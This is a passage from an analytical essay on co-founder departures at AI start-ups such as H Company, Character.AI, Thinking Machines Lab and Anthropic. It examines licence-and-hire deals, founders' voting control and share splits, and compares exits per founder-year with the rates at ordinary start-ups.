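H announced their departure on LinkedIn on Friday 23 August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *3 Co-Founders Leave French AI Startup H Amid ‘Operational Differences’*. It gave only the vague reason of "operational differences". Tuyls was a little more specific. According to The Decoder, he told The Information that there had been "operational and business disagreements" among the founders and that the decision was very difficult for everyone involved. His account is the best evidence available because he was one of those who left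 and he spoke under his own name. H said it still had its investors' support and would release models and products before the end of the year.

People close to H later told BeBeez, a news site that covers private investment, that the three had taken no active part in the company for months before they left. "Some of the employees never saw the cofounders," one said. If this is true, three of the scientists whose names had helped H raise $220 million were hardly working there by the time H announced the money, or stopped soon afterwards. But these sources were anonymous, and people who remain at a company have an interest in playing down the loss of those who left.

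Verdict instead reports that the three are thought to have left because investors had too much control over the company's direction, but it does not say who thinks so. A LinkedIn essay, *Why Did Three Cofounders Exit Billionaire-Backed AI Startup "H"*, also points to the power of investors, but it is an opinion piece. Neither H nor Tuyls blamed the investors in their public explanations. Investors may still have played a part, since founders can disagree about what their investors want, but there is no good evidence that they did.

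Verdict may have confused these departures with Kantor's, which did involve a dispute with the board.

### The fourth founder and the new chief executive

In November 2024 H launched its first product, Runner H, a platform for building agents. Kantor, now the sole chief executive, told Fortune (2024) that the departures were "the past" and that H had a growing team of 50 engineers and sales staff in Paris and London. He expected companies to use the product for jobs such as testing websites and finding people to hire.

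Kantor was gone seven months later. On 13 June 2025, Sifted's *H Company CEO Charles Kantor replaced by former Palantir exec* (2025) reported that Gautier Cloix had taken over. Cloix had run the French business of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, for ten years. H's chief operating officer, Mike Benchimol, who had joined just after the first three founders left, also stepped down after about ten months.

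Kantor had wanted H to build its own AI infrastructure, which would have meant raising about a billion euros. One of BeBeez's sources said investors had already offered to fund it. Another said the board would have thought it the wrong time, given the company's leadership problems. If so, the first three departures helped cause the fourth by making the board less willing to back the founder who had stayed. A third source said the board and the leadership team had been talking to Cloix for months, so the break was probably not sudden.

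Jones (2025) reported in July that Sifre was the only founder still on the staff. H had therefore lost four of its five founders by the time Verdict's article appeared in January 2026, but Verdict counted only three departures. Including the fourth would have made H look even more unstable, but it would have been hard to fit into an argument about better-paid jobs at incumbents.

H has continued to release products under Cloix. In June 2026 Journal du Net's *HoloTab* (2026) described a free Chrome extension whose agent operates websites for the user. Such an agent looks at the screen, picks something to click or type, checks the result, and then picks the next step, so it can use software designed only for people. Boero (2026), in *Le Français H Company laisse son IA prendre la main sur l'écran*, interviewed Cloix in December about how H protects its customers' data when agents work this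 way. For example, the agent stops before placing an order so that a person makes the final decision.

H does not seem to have announced another funding round as large as its first. Investors may be less interested than they were in 2024, or H may not need the money, since an agent for office software can cost much less to develop than the largest general-purpose models. Its revenue is not public. H did survive long enough after losing nearly all its founders to release several products.

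### Better offers and disagreements

Gross's move is a reasonable example of what Verdict described. A much richer company wanted SSI's people, reportedly tried to buy the start-up, and hired one of its founders within weeks. Pay probably influenced his decision, though Gross has not said so and his package is unknown.

H's case does not fit, because there is no sign that Google or any other incumbent had recruited Tuyls, Wierstra and Perolat, and paying them more would not have settled a disagreement about how to run the business. Under the usual American vesting schedule, they would have left without any shares. French companies can use different terms, but people who leave a few months after a $220 million investment are unlikely to be leaving for money.

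A weaker version of Verdict's argument is still plausible. Well-known AI researchers can easily find another good job, so they have less reason than most founders to put up with colleagues they disagree with. High demand for researchers could then break up a founding team even if no competitor made an offer. This might also apply to Zoph and Metz, who were unhappy with Murati's decisions as well as in talks with OpenAI. Unlike the argument about pay, though, this one describes a problem that a start-up could not solve by raising more money.

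Thinking Machines Lab, SSI and H had 14 co-founders in total, and eight had left by mid-January 2026. Four went to OpenAI or Meta. The other four left H after disagreements with their fellow founders or the board. So even among Verdict's examples, only half of the departures clearly involved an incumbent, and Murati says one of those, Zoph's, was a dismissal.

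## Noam Shazeer, Character.AI and Google's $2.7 billion rehire

Character.AI fits the argument better than H Company does, although it is not on Verdict's list of spin-offs. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to found it. In August 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought both back, probably the most expensive rehire on record. Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy four months later.

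### From Google to Character.AI

Shazeer joined Google in 2000. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) lists work ranging from the search engine's spelling correction to mixture of experts, the cost-saving technique behind the Switch Transformer. Shazeer and Zoph wrote the paper on that model with a third author. Shazeer also co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models.

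By 2021 Shazeer and De Freitas had helped build LaMDA, an early chatbot that Google was slow to turn into a product. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, Kahn (2026) writes that Shazeer left in frustration over the delay. Kahn also describes a leaked anonymous memo, thought to be Shazeer's, whose writer called Google too bureaucratic, slow and cautious to beat smaller competitors. Kahn does not mention pay in this account of Shazeer's first exit.

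Character.AI's users talk to AI characters, most of them created by other users. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, though it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz, one of its backers, later led Thinking Machines Lab's seed round.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

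Character.AI announced the deal with Google on 2 August 2024, according to Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024). Google's Delaware lawyers, Potter Anderson (2024), write that Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language-model technology, and that both founders and some of the research team returned to Google. Harrison Dupré writes that dozens of employees went with them. Character.AI was also to receive new funding, but did not disclose how much.

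In such a deal, the buyer pays the start-up to license its technology. "Non-exclusive" means the start-up can keep using the technology and license it to others. The licence also protects the buyer, because it leaves the start-up little ground for a trade-secret lawsuit over what its former engineers know.

The founders and the staff the buyer has chosen then resign and sign new contracts. The buyer can pay them partly in shares that vest over several years. Everyone else still works for the start-up.

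The licence fee belongs to the start-up, but a company that has just lost its leading researchers may have no good use for billions of dollars. It can pass most of the money to its shareholders. From the $2.7 billion fee, for example, a start-up could keep a hypothetical $200 million to stay in business and distribute the other $2.5 billion in proportion to people's shares.

| Shareholder | Stake | Payment |
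|---|---|---|
| Founder | 20% | $500 million |
| Venture fund that paid $100 million for its shares | 10% | $250 million |
| Engineer whose shares have all vested | 0.1% | $2.5 million |
| Engineer hired six months ago, with no vested shares | None | Nothing |

The fund makes two and a half times its money, although nobody has bought the company. The new engineer gets nothing unless the start-up agrees to vest their shares early. Staff who stay may also need new shares, since their old ones are now worth much less.

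Google and Character.AI did not announce how the money was divided. Kahn writes that Shazeer is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal. He could hardly have made that much unless a lot of the money went to shareholders, so the investors probably did well too.

Google did not buy Character.AI, which remained a separate company with its own users, debts and legal risks. Avoiding an acquisition also saved time, because a company must normally notify the American antitrust agencies before it buys shares or assets above a certain value (about $120 million in 2024) and then wait, usually for 30 days. Hiring people does not count as buying an asset, and taking a non-exclusive licence generally does not either.

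Competition authorities can still investigate, and Reuters noted at the time that they were already examining similar deals by Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft had hired most of the staff of Inflection, another chatbot start-up, in March 2024. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that September that the deal was a merger, but cleared it because it was unlikely to harm competition much. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had designed the Character.AI deal to avoid a merger review. The inquiry was at an early stage, and Bloomberg did not report any finding of wrongdoing.

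### What Google got for its money

Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini. He worked on its pre-training, the expensive first stage of training, according to 智东西's *突发！谷歌Gemini联席负责人，被OpenAI挖了* (2026). On 17 June 2026, a little over 22 months after the deal, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. If Google had paid the $2.7 billion only for his time, that would have come to about $4 million a day.

It is hard to say what Shazeer contributed. Google thanked him for "meaningful contributions" in a statement to the trade magazine CRN but did not list them (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). Kahn wrote that by June 2026 Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on benchmark leaderboards, behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese developers. Seven months earlier, however, Gemini 3 Pro had led many similar rankings, and Google has since released Gemini 4. Hundreds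 of people work on these models, so their rankings are weak evidence of what he contributed.

Kahn also reports that Google's shares fell by more than 5% on the Monday after Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced their departures. Because Google is worth trillions of dollars, that loss was many times the price of the Character.AI deal. But stock markets were tumbling worldwide at about the same time, according to a headline that Fortune ran beside Kahn's article, so the drop is not a reliable measure of how much investors valued the two men.

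Siegler is harsher. In *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (2026), he calls the deal a "complete and total fail" because Google paid mainly for Shazeer and kept him for less than two years. He also considers the licence to Character.AI's technology effectively worthless. He may be right, but he bases this on what the technology would fetch in October 2026, when it was two years older. Google could have learned something useful from it in 2024.

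Google also hired several of Shazeer's top colleagues, which Siegler counts only as a loss to Character.AI. De Freitas returned to Google in August 2024 and may still work there, since Haranas and Kahn both mention his return in their articles on Shazeer's exit and neither says he has left. If he and most of the researchers stayed, Google got more for its $2.7 billion than Shazeer's 22 months of work.

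### Why Shazeer left again

Shazeer has not said publicly why he left. Kahn thought money was an unlikely reason for someone already so rich, although OpenAI's expected stock-market listing could make him much richer. Kahn also guessed that any earn-out had ended. An earn-out is a part of the price that sellers receive only if they meet certain conditions, which may include staying for a set period. An earn-out could have kept Shazeer at Google for a year or two, after which he would have been free to leave.

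Current and former employees told Kahn that Google DeepMind was still bureaucratic and averse to risk, so Shazeer may have left twice for the same reason. The work at OpenAI may also have attracted him. According to 智东西, he became head of architecture research there, to explore new designs for AI models and develop the Transformer further. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) also describes the job as research into ways of building models. Sam Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and that it "only took 10 years".

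Shazeer moved from one incumbent to another, as Metz did two months later in leaving OpenAI for Meta. Shazeer had never worked at OpenAI, so his move was not a boomerang hire.

### Character.AI without its founders

Character.AI's general counsel became interim chief executive, according to Law360's *Character.AI General Counsel Will Become Interim CEO*. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and both founders over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had killed himself after long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. She also sued Google, although it had avoided buying Character.AI. Other families brought similar cases, and the companies agreed to settle them in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

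The company's finances became public when its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed a sworn declaration with the bankruptcy court. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) gives the main figures.

| | Earlier | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription revenue | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million |
| Monthly advertising revenue | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million |

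About 12 million people used the app each month, for an average of two hours a day. But the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month before interest and tax, on monthly revenue of $5.3 million. Computing made up 45% of its monthly costs of around $14 million, or about $6 million, which was more than its revenue. Since October 2025 it had also barred users under 18 from open-ended chats.

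In September 2026 Disney hired Karandeep Anand, who was then running Character.AI, as its first chief technology officer. Siegler writes that Anand took much of his technical team with him. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under Chapter 11, a court protects a company from its creditors while it reorganizes or sells its assets. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

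Disney opened the bidding at $20 million. Character.AI's statement on the auction, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), describes Disney's purchase as a non-exclusive licence together with certain legal claims. Google's licence was also non-exclusive, though Siegler had expected Disney to get "actual IP" instead. Disney in effect repeated Google's deal for less than a hundredth of the price, by hiring the chief executive and part of the technical staff and then bidding for a licence.

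The app itself went to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, for more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the buyer, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Before the auction, 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale because of children's chat records. Character.AI says the sale will exclude the accounts of users under 18. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

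The loss of the founders probably contributed to this failure, but it cannot be the only cause. Setzer died in February 2024, while Shazeer and De Freitas were still in charge, and Siegler accepts that the safety problems began before the deal. Subscription revenue kept growing after the founders left. But running its models was the company's largest cost, and researchers as good as those Google took might have reduced that cost and made the chatbots safer.

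### Which investors were paid

Thinking Machines Lab's investors received nothing when Tulloch, Zoph, Metz and Weng left. Google could likewise have tried to hire Shazeer without paying Character.AI. It probably paid because it also wanted dozens of his colleagues, and because Shazeer, who ran the company, could insist on a deal that rewarded its shareholders. Zoph and Metz had wanted a deal too, but Murati controlled Thinking Machines' board.

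Thinking Machines Lab's investors got nothing, but they may still do better than Character.AI's. Their shares will be worth about 3.3 times what they paid if the company's new round closes as planned. Investors who bought into Character.AI at a $1 billion valuation would have received about 2.7 times their money if the company had passed on Google's entire payment in proportion to their shares. However, they would have received it in cash, two years before the bankruptcy.

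Employees who stayed at Character.AI and kept their shares are in a much worse position. In a bankruptcy, creditors must be repaid before shareholders get anything. The two winning bids total about $52 million, not all of it in cash, and the company owes more than $50 million.

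## Anthropic, a spin-off that kept its founders

Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in January 2021. All seven still worked there when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, almost six years later. Thinking Machines Lab lost its first co-founder after about eight months. People have offered several explanations for Anthropic's record, but some cite things that did not exist in the company's early years.

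### Seven founders or eight

The figures below come from *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which took them from the registration statement Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. The values are based on $58.90 a share, the price investors paid in May and June, adjusted for a later share split.

| Co-founder | Role in October 2026 | Shares | Value |
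|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 million | $14.4 billion |
| Chris Olah | Head of research on how models work internally | 242.9 million | $14.3 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 million | $14.3 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 million | $14.3 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 million | $14.2 billion |
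| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 million | $14.2 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 million | $13.7 billion |

In January, Sources reported that none of Anthropic's seven co-founders had quit. On 24 November, The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) described all seven as still leading the company, and the press had reported no exit by early December.

Anthropic has seven or eight founders, depending on whether Benjamin Mann is counted, and none of them has left. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports a footnote in the filing about Mann, who is "often referred to as a co-founder" but does not belong to the group that controls the founders' votes. Mann has been at Anthropic since January 2021 and co-leads its experimental products team. Anthropic itself called him a co-founder twelve days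 before the filing.

Anthropic does not seem to have left departed founders off its list to improve its record, as a company could if it settled the list years later. Dario Amodei already gave the number as seven in 2024, and Mann, whom the list omits, is still there. But the list does not cover early employees, and a count that included them, as some did for Thinking Machines Lab, would very likely show some departures.

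Anthropic has not kept everyone. John Schulman stayed about five months before he helped found Thinking Machines Lab. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee has been there for nine months. The short tenure mostly reflects fast hiring. If more than half of Anthropic's roughly 5,000 employees joined in the past nine months, the median would be below nine months even if nobody had ever left.

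### The break with OpenAI

Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. According to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, some of the seven founders had met more than a decade earlier.

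This could explain why none of them became a boomerang hire. Zoph, Metz and Weng could return to OpenAI without contradicting anything they had said about it. A founder who had left because she distrusted OpenAI's management would find that much harder, and she might well have had similar doubts about Google or Meta.

Having worked together before does not seem to be enough to keep founders together. All six founders of Thinking Machines Lab had been at OpenAI, and four of H Company's five came from Google DeepMind. A stated mission is not enough either, since Safe Superintelligence was founded solely to build a safe superintelligence and still lost Daniel Gross. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, had left their previous employer together over one dispute, which probably showed each of them how committed the others were. But people are now describing those motives after five years of success.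 If the company had failed, they might instead say that the seven founders left because they did not get along with their boss.

By 2026 many people outside Anthropic disputed that it still served its purpose. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit in September over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision. If only a shared concern about safety held the founders together, an argument over whether the company had betrayed that concern should be the most likely thing to divide them. So far Anthropic has lost allies and at least one researcher over it, but none of its seven founders. They may think the critics are wrong or have other reasons to stay.

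### Equal shares and promises to give them away

The seven co-founders each own about 1.4% of the company, and the largest stake is only about 5% bigger than the smallest. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, quotes the filing's statement that "Each co-founder is paid equal compensation", although two of the seven run the company. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told her that this was unusual, and that founders' pay normally diverges as it becomes tied to their jobs.

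Equal shares remove one common cause of resentment. The filing gives the founders' stakes as of September 2026, not the original division, but their closeness after nearly six years suggests that the founders split the company evenly from the start. It is less clear whether the even split kept them at Anthropic. Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and H Company have not published how their founders divided the shares, so nobody can check whether companies with unequal splits lost more founders.

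The founders' shares also give them less reason to stay than their value suggests. On the usual four-year schedule, shares granted in January 2021 would have fully vested by January 2025, and a founder who left after that would have kept them all. Newer grants do depend on staying. In 2026 Anthropic gave each of the Amodeis options and shares that would be worth about $505 million if the company were valued at $2 trillion, and the share awards pay out over several years. But their existing stakes would each be worth about $28 billion at that valuation, so the new grants add less than 2%.

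Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. The pledges are not legally binding, according to Gerut. In some form, they date back several years. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026), a former employee, recalls a recruiter asking him in late 2022 or soon after whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity, and telling him that all the co-founders had made the pledge. Vendrov warns that he is writing from memory and giving only the gist of conversations.

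The founders' pledge to give their money away does not make them harder for a rival to recruit, and may make them easier. Suppose a founder can have either $1 billion in new Anthropic shares or $1 billion in Meta shares. After honouring the pledge, she keeps $200 million of the first and all of the second. If she cares about her own wealth, the pledge makes Meta's offer more attractive. If she cares only about how much she can give away, the two are worth the same to her. The pledge is better understood as a modest sign of what the founders were like when they made it, since the shares they promised in 2022 might have become worthless.

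### Voting control arrived in November 2026

The founders control Anthropic through a single share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as Class F stock, issued to the Founder LLC, a company the co-founders own, just before the public offering. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters but no right to profit.

The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of them are enough, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Four founders who together own about 6% of the company could carry a vote against the other three and every public shareholder. The founders can also give away nearly all their stock without losing this voting power. If no majority forms, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas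 from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The founders do not control the board alone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects four of the seven directors, and the Class F share carries the right to choose the other three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who hold their own voting class, side with them.

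The founders' control ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days. That gives any one founder little reason to stay for the sake of the others, because five would have to leave before they lost control. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover by outsiders. The rules seem designed to protect the company from its new shareholders, with keeping the founders in their jobs at most a secondary aim.

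The share also cannot explain why the founders stayed until now. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and its *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change. On 7 October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described a charter that still did not include it. At that time, common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, while investors elected one and the trust elected the rest. The other five founders had no seat on the board.

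Those five were in some respects no better placed than Zoph, who could not overrule Murati, yet they stayed for nearly six years without any special voting rights. Founders evidently accept having little formal power when they broadly agree with the people who have it. The new share may still help keep founders in future, because one who left the LLC would lose an equal vote in one of the world's most valuable companies.

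### Staying because the company succeeded

Founders may stay because their company is doing well. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading, but later fell towards $1 trillion. Meta's largest reported offer to Andrew Tulloch, $1.5 billion, is about a tenth of what each Anthropic founder's stake was worth at the spring price. The founders could accept such an offer and keep their vested shares, but the money would hardly change their lives, and they would give up a leading position at a company that other researchers want to join. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI among the company's recruits.

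On this view, Verdict's critics have cause and effect backwards. Anthropic's founders stayed because the company succeeded, and their staying was at most one reason for its success. The two could also reinforce each other, since stable leadership helps a company do well, and success gives its leaders less reason to leave.

OpenAI does not fit this explanation well. It was the most successful AI start-up when co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman left in 2024, but its success did not prevent a fight over who should run it. Google was also rich and successful both times Noam Shazeer left.

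Commercial success also can't explain why Anthropic's founders stayed at first. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, according to the investment site inter.capital, so it had no Claude revenue for its first two years. Thinking Machines Lab and H Company each lost three co-founders early on, while Anthropic lost none at the same stage.

### Few bidders in 2021 and 2022

Perhaps the founders stayed in those years because nobody was trying very hard to hire them away. The huge sums in the other cases all date from 2024 or later. Researchers were already well paid in 2021, but no competitor is known to have offered any of the founders hundreds of millions of dollars then. By the time such offers became common, Anthropic was more than three years old and its founders had valuable shares.

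Character.AI gives this explanation some support. Its founders also left an incumbent in 2021, and they stayed at their start-up until Google made its offer in 2024, even though they had no quarrel over safety to keep them from returning. In early 2024, Anthropic and Character.AI were spin-offs of the same age, and both had kept their founders. Anthropic's record became exceptional only after incumbents began to pay such sums.

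The lack of bidders only partly explains why Anthropic kept its founders. H Company's founders fell out in 2024 without any known offer from a competitor, so a lack of offers does not keep a founding team together if its members disagree about the business. Anthropic's seven founders seem to have agreed on more than H's five did, and that agreement is the only explanation that has applied from the first day until now. Two years without serious offers then gave them time to build a company worth staying for. A spin-off that starts in 2026 can choose founders who trust one another and divide the shares equally, but it will probably receive its first large offer within months.

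## How often founders leave AI labs and ordinary start-ups

Anthropic kept all seven of its founders and Thinking Machines Lab lost most of its six, so neither is a reliable guide to how often founders leave. In January 2026 Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the cloud-computing company Hyperbolic, posted a tally of the founders that six AI labs had lost. The tally was the closest thing to a base rate at the time, but Jin chose famous labs, and not all of them are spin-offs.

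| Lab | Co-founders | Gone in Jin's tally | Gone by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 42 | 16 | 25 |

The share of founders who had left rose from 38% to 60% in less than a year, but eight of the nine new departures were from Elon Musk's xAI. Greg Yang left in January, and Jimmy Ba, Tony Wu and Toby Pohlen followed in February, according to AI Directory. In mid-March, Fortune (2026) counted two founders besides Musk still at xAI. Twelve days later both had left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

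Musk's rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI "was not built right first time around". He may therefore have been glad to see some of the founders go. xAI had one of the world's largest clusters of AI chips and the backing of one of the world's richest men, so a shortage of money or computing power cannot explain their departures.

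Two entries in the table are debatable. *OpenAI Keeps Losing Its Cofounders* (Shibu) listed Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba as the only OpenAI founders left in August 2024. Altman still runs the company, and Brockman spends most of his time writing code, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, a July 2026 chart of the company's managers. But Zaremba now works on a $25 billion "AI resilience" programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the organization's non-profit side, as Heath (2026) reported in June. If that counts as leaving the company, nine of OpenAI's eleven founders have left.

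DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 but stayed as chairman, so he does not count as a departed founder. Mustafa Suleyman, the founder who did leave, later co-founded another start-up, Inflection.

### Exits per founder-year

OpenAI has lost 73% of its founders and Thinking Machines Lab 67%, but OpenAI's eight founders left over more than eight years and Thinking Machines Lab's four left in less than eighteen months. Older companies have had more time to lose founders, so a fair comparison has to account for time.

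One way is to divide the number of exits by the total time that all the founders spent at the company. A founder who works there for one year adds one founder-year, and so do two founders who work there for six months each. Counting from the launch of Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, Andrew Tulloch stayed 8 months, Zoph and Metz 11 each, and Lilian Weng 17. Mira Murati and John Schulman had each been there 22 months by early December 2026. That makes 91 founder-months, or 7.6 founder-years, and

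4 exits ÷ 7.6 founder-years ≈ 0.53 exits per founder-year.

If founders kept leaving at that rate, about 41% of them would be gone within a year.

By the same date, Anthropic's seven founders had each been there for 71 months, counting from January 2021. That is 497 founder-months, or about 41 founder-years, without a departure. Contrary Research dates Dario Amodei's leaving OpenAI to December 2020, but starting the count a month earlier would barely change the total.

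| Lab | Founder-years | Exits | Exits per founder-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 7.6 | 4 | 0.53 |
| xAI | About 29 | 11 | About 0.38 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| OpenAI | At least 50 | 8 | At most 0.16 |
| Anthropic | 41 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's figure is an upper limit because some of its earliest exits are hard to date. The three founders who never left account for 33 founder-years, and Ilya Sutskever and Schulman, who left in 2024, account for another 17. The other six founders' time at the company can only add to this total, which would lower the rate. OpenAI has lost a larger share of its founders than Thinking Machines Lab, but at less than a third of the rate.

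These rates are very imprecise. If Weng had stayed in good health and kept her job until December, Thinking Machines Lab's rate would be 0.38. If its founders started work in late 2024, as some reports suggest, it would be about 0.44. With only four exits in 7.6 founder-years, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.14 to 1.35. Even that range assumes that each founder decided independently, and Zoph and Metz plainly did not.

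The gap between Thinking Machines Lab and Anthropic is still too wide to be luck. If founders had been equally likely to leave both companies, the chance that all four exits would be from Thinking Machines Lab is less than one in a thousand. But commentators wrote about these companies because founders left Thinking Machines Lab and stayed at Anthropic. The best and worst records in any group will differ a lot, and that difference is weak evidence about the companies in between.

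### The first 18 months of eleven spin-offs

A better test must include spin-offs that have not featured in articles about departures. The table below covers companies based outside China that develop general-purpose AI models or agents, launched between January 2021 and June 2025, had at least one founder who came from Google, OpenAI or Meta, and raised at least $100 million within 18 months of launching. It counts only departures in those 18 months, so that Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab are compared over the same length of time.

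| Spin-off | Launch | Co-founders | Left within 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2021 | 7 | 0 |
| Character.AI | November 2021 | 2 | 0 |
| Inflection | March 2022 | 3 | 0 |
| Adept | April 2022 | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| xAI | July 2023 | 12 | 1 |
| Sakana AI | Mid-2023 | 3 | 0 |
| H Company | Early 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| Reflection AI | Early 2024 | 2 | 0 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 3 | 1 |
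| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | | 53 | 12 |

Twelve of the 53 founders, or 23%, left within 18 months. Eight of them were at H Company and Thinking Machines Lab. The other nine companies lost four of their 42 founders, about 10%, and six of the eleven companies lost no founders. Founders, at least, did not typically leave for incumbents within months, although Verdict thought it had become the norm for spin-offs to lose their best people this way.

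Six of the twelve moved to an incumbent, either OpenAI or Meta, in their first 18 months. They were about one in nine of the 53 founders. Of the other six, four left H after disagreements, and Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar left Adept to start another company. Some accounts name only three Adept founders, which would mean Adept lost a larger share of its founders.

Launch date seems to matter a good deal. The seven companies that launched from 2021 to 2023 lost 3 of their 37 founders in the period, while the four that launched later lost 9 of 16. This fits the idea that incumbents' enormous offers made founders harder to keep, although four companies is a very small sample and H's losses had another cause.

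The older spin-offs would look worse over a longer period. Inflection lost Suleyman and Karén Simonyan to Microsoft after two years, Google took back Character.AI's founders after nearly three, and xAI lost ten more people. But the list probably misses some companies that met the conditions, and those are more likely to have kept their founders, since small start-ups usually get into the news because of a departure.

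Some well-funded spin-offs are too young to include. David Silver left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026. It raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Yann LeCun's Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs is also less than 18 months old.

### Founders of ordinary start-ups

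The best figures on ordinary start-ups come from Carta, whose software thousands of American companies use to track who owns their shares. *Cofounder Departure Rates by Year After Founding* (Walker, 2025) covers 22,352 founders who started companies in teams of two or three. The companies were incorporated in the United States between early 2016 and mid-2023, and each had raised at least one round of venture capital. After three years, 17.1% of the founders who started in the first quarter of 2017 had left, compared with nearly one in four of those who started in late 2021.

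If the exits are spread evenly over three years, those shares equal 0.06 to 0.09 exits per founder-year. Thinking Machines Lab's founders left six to eight times as fast. Safe Superintelligence's rate of 0.17 is also higher, but it is based on one exit, Daniel Gross's. At ordinary rates, a company would have about a one-in-three chance of losing at least one founder over six founder-years, so his departure is not unusual.

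Anthropic's record, however, is unusual even by the standards of ordinary start-ups. At Carta's rates, about three founders would be expected to leave in 41 founder-years, and the chance that none would is between 3% and 7%. Most start-ups of Anthropic's age and number of founders would have lost at least one, although Jin's tally makes it look as if AI labs lose founders and Anthropic is normal.

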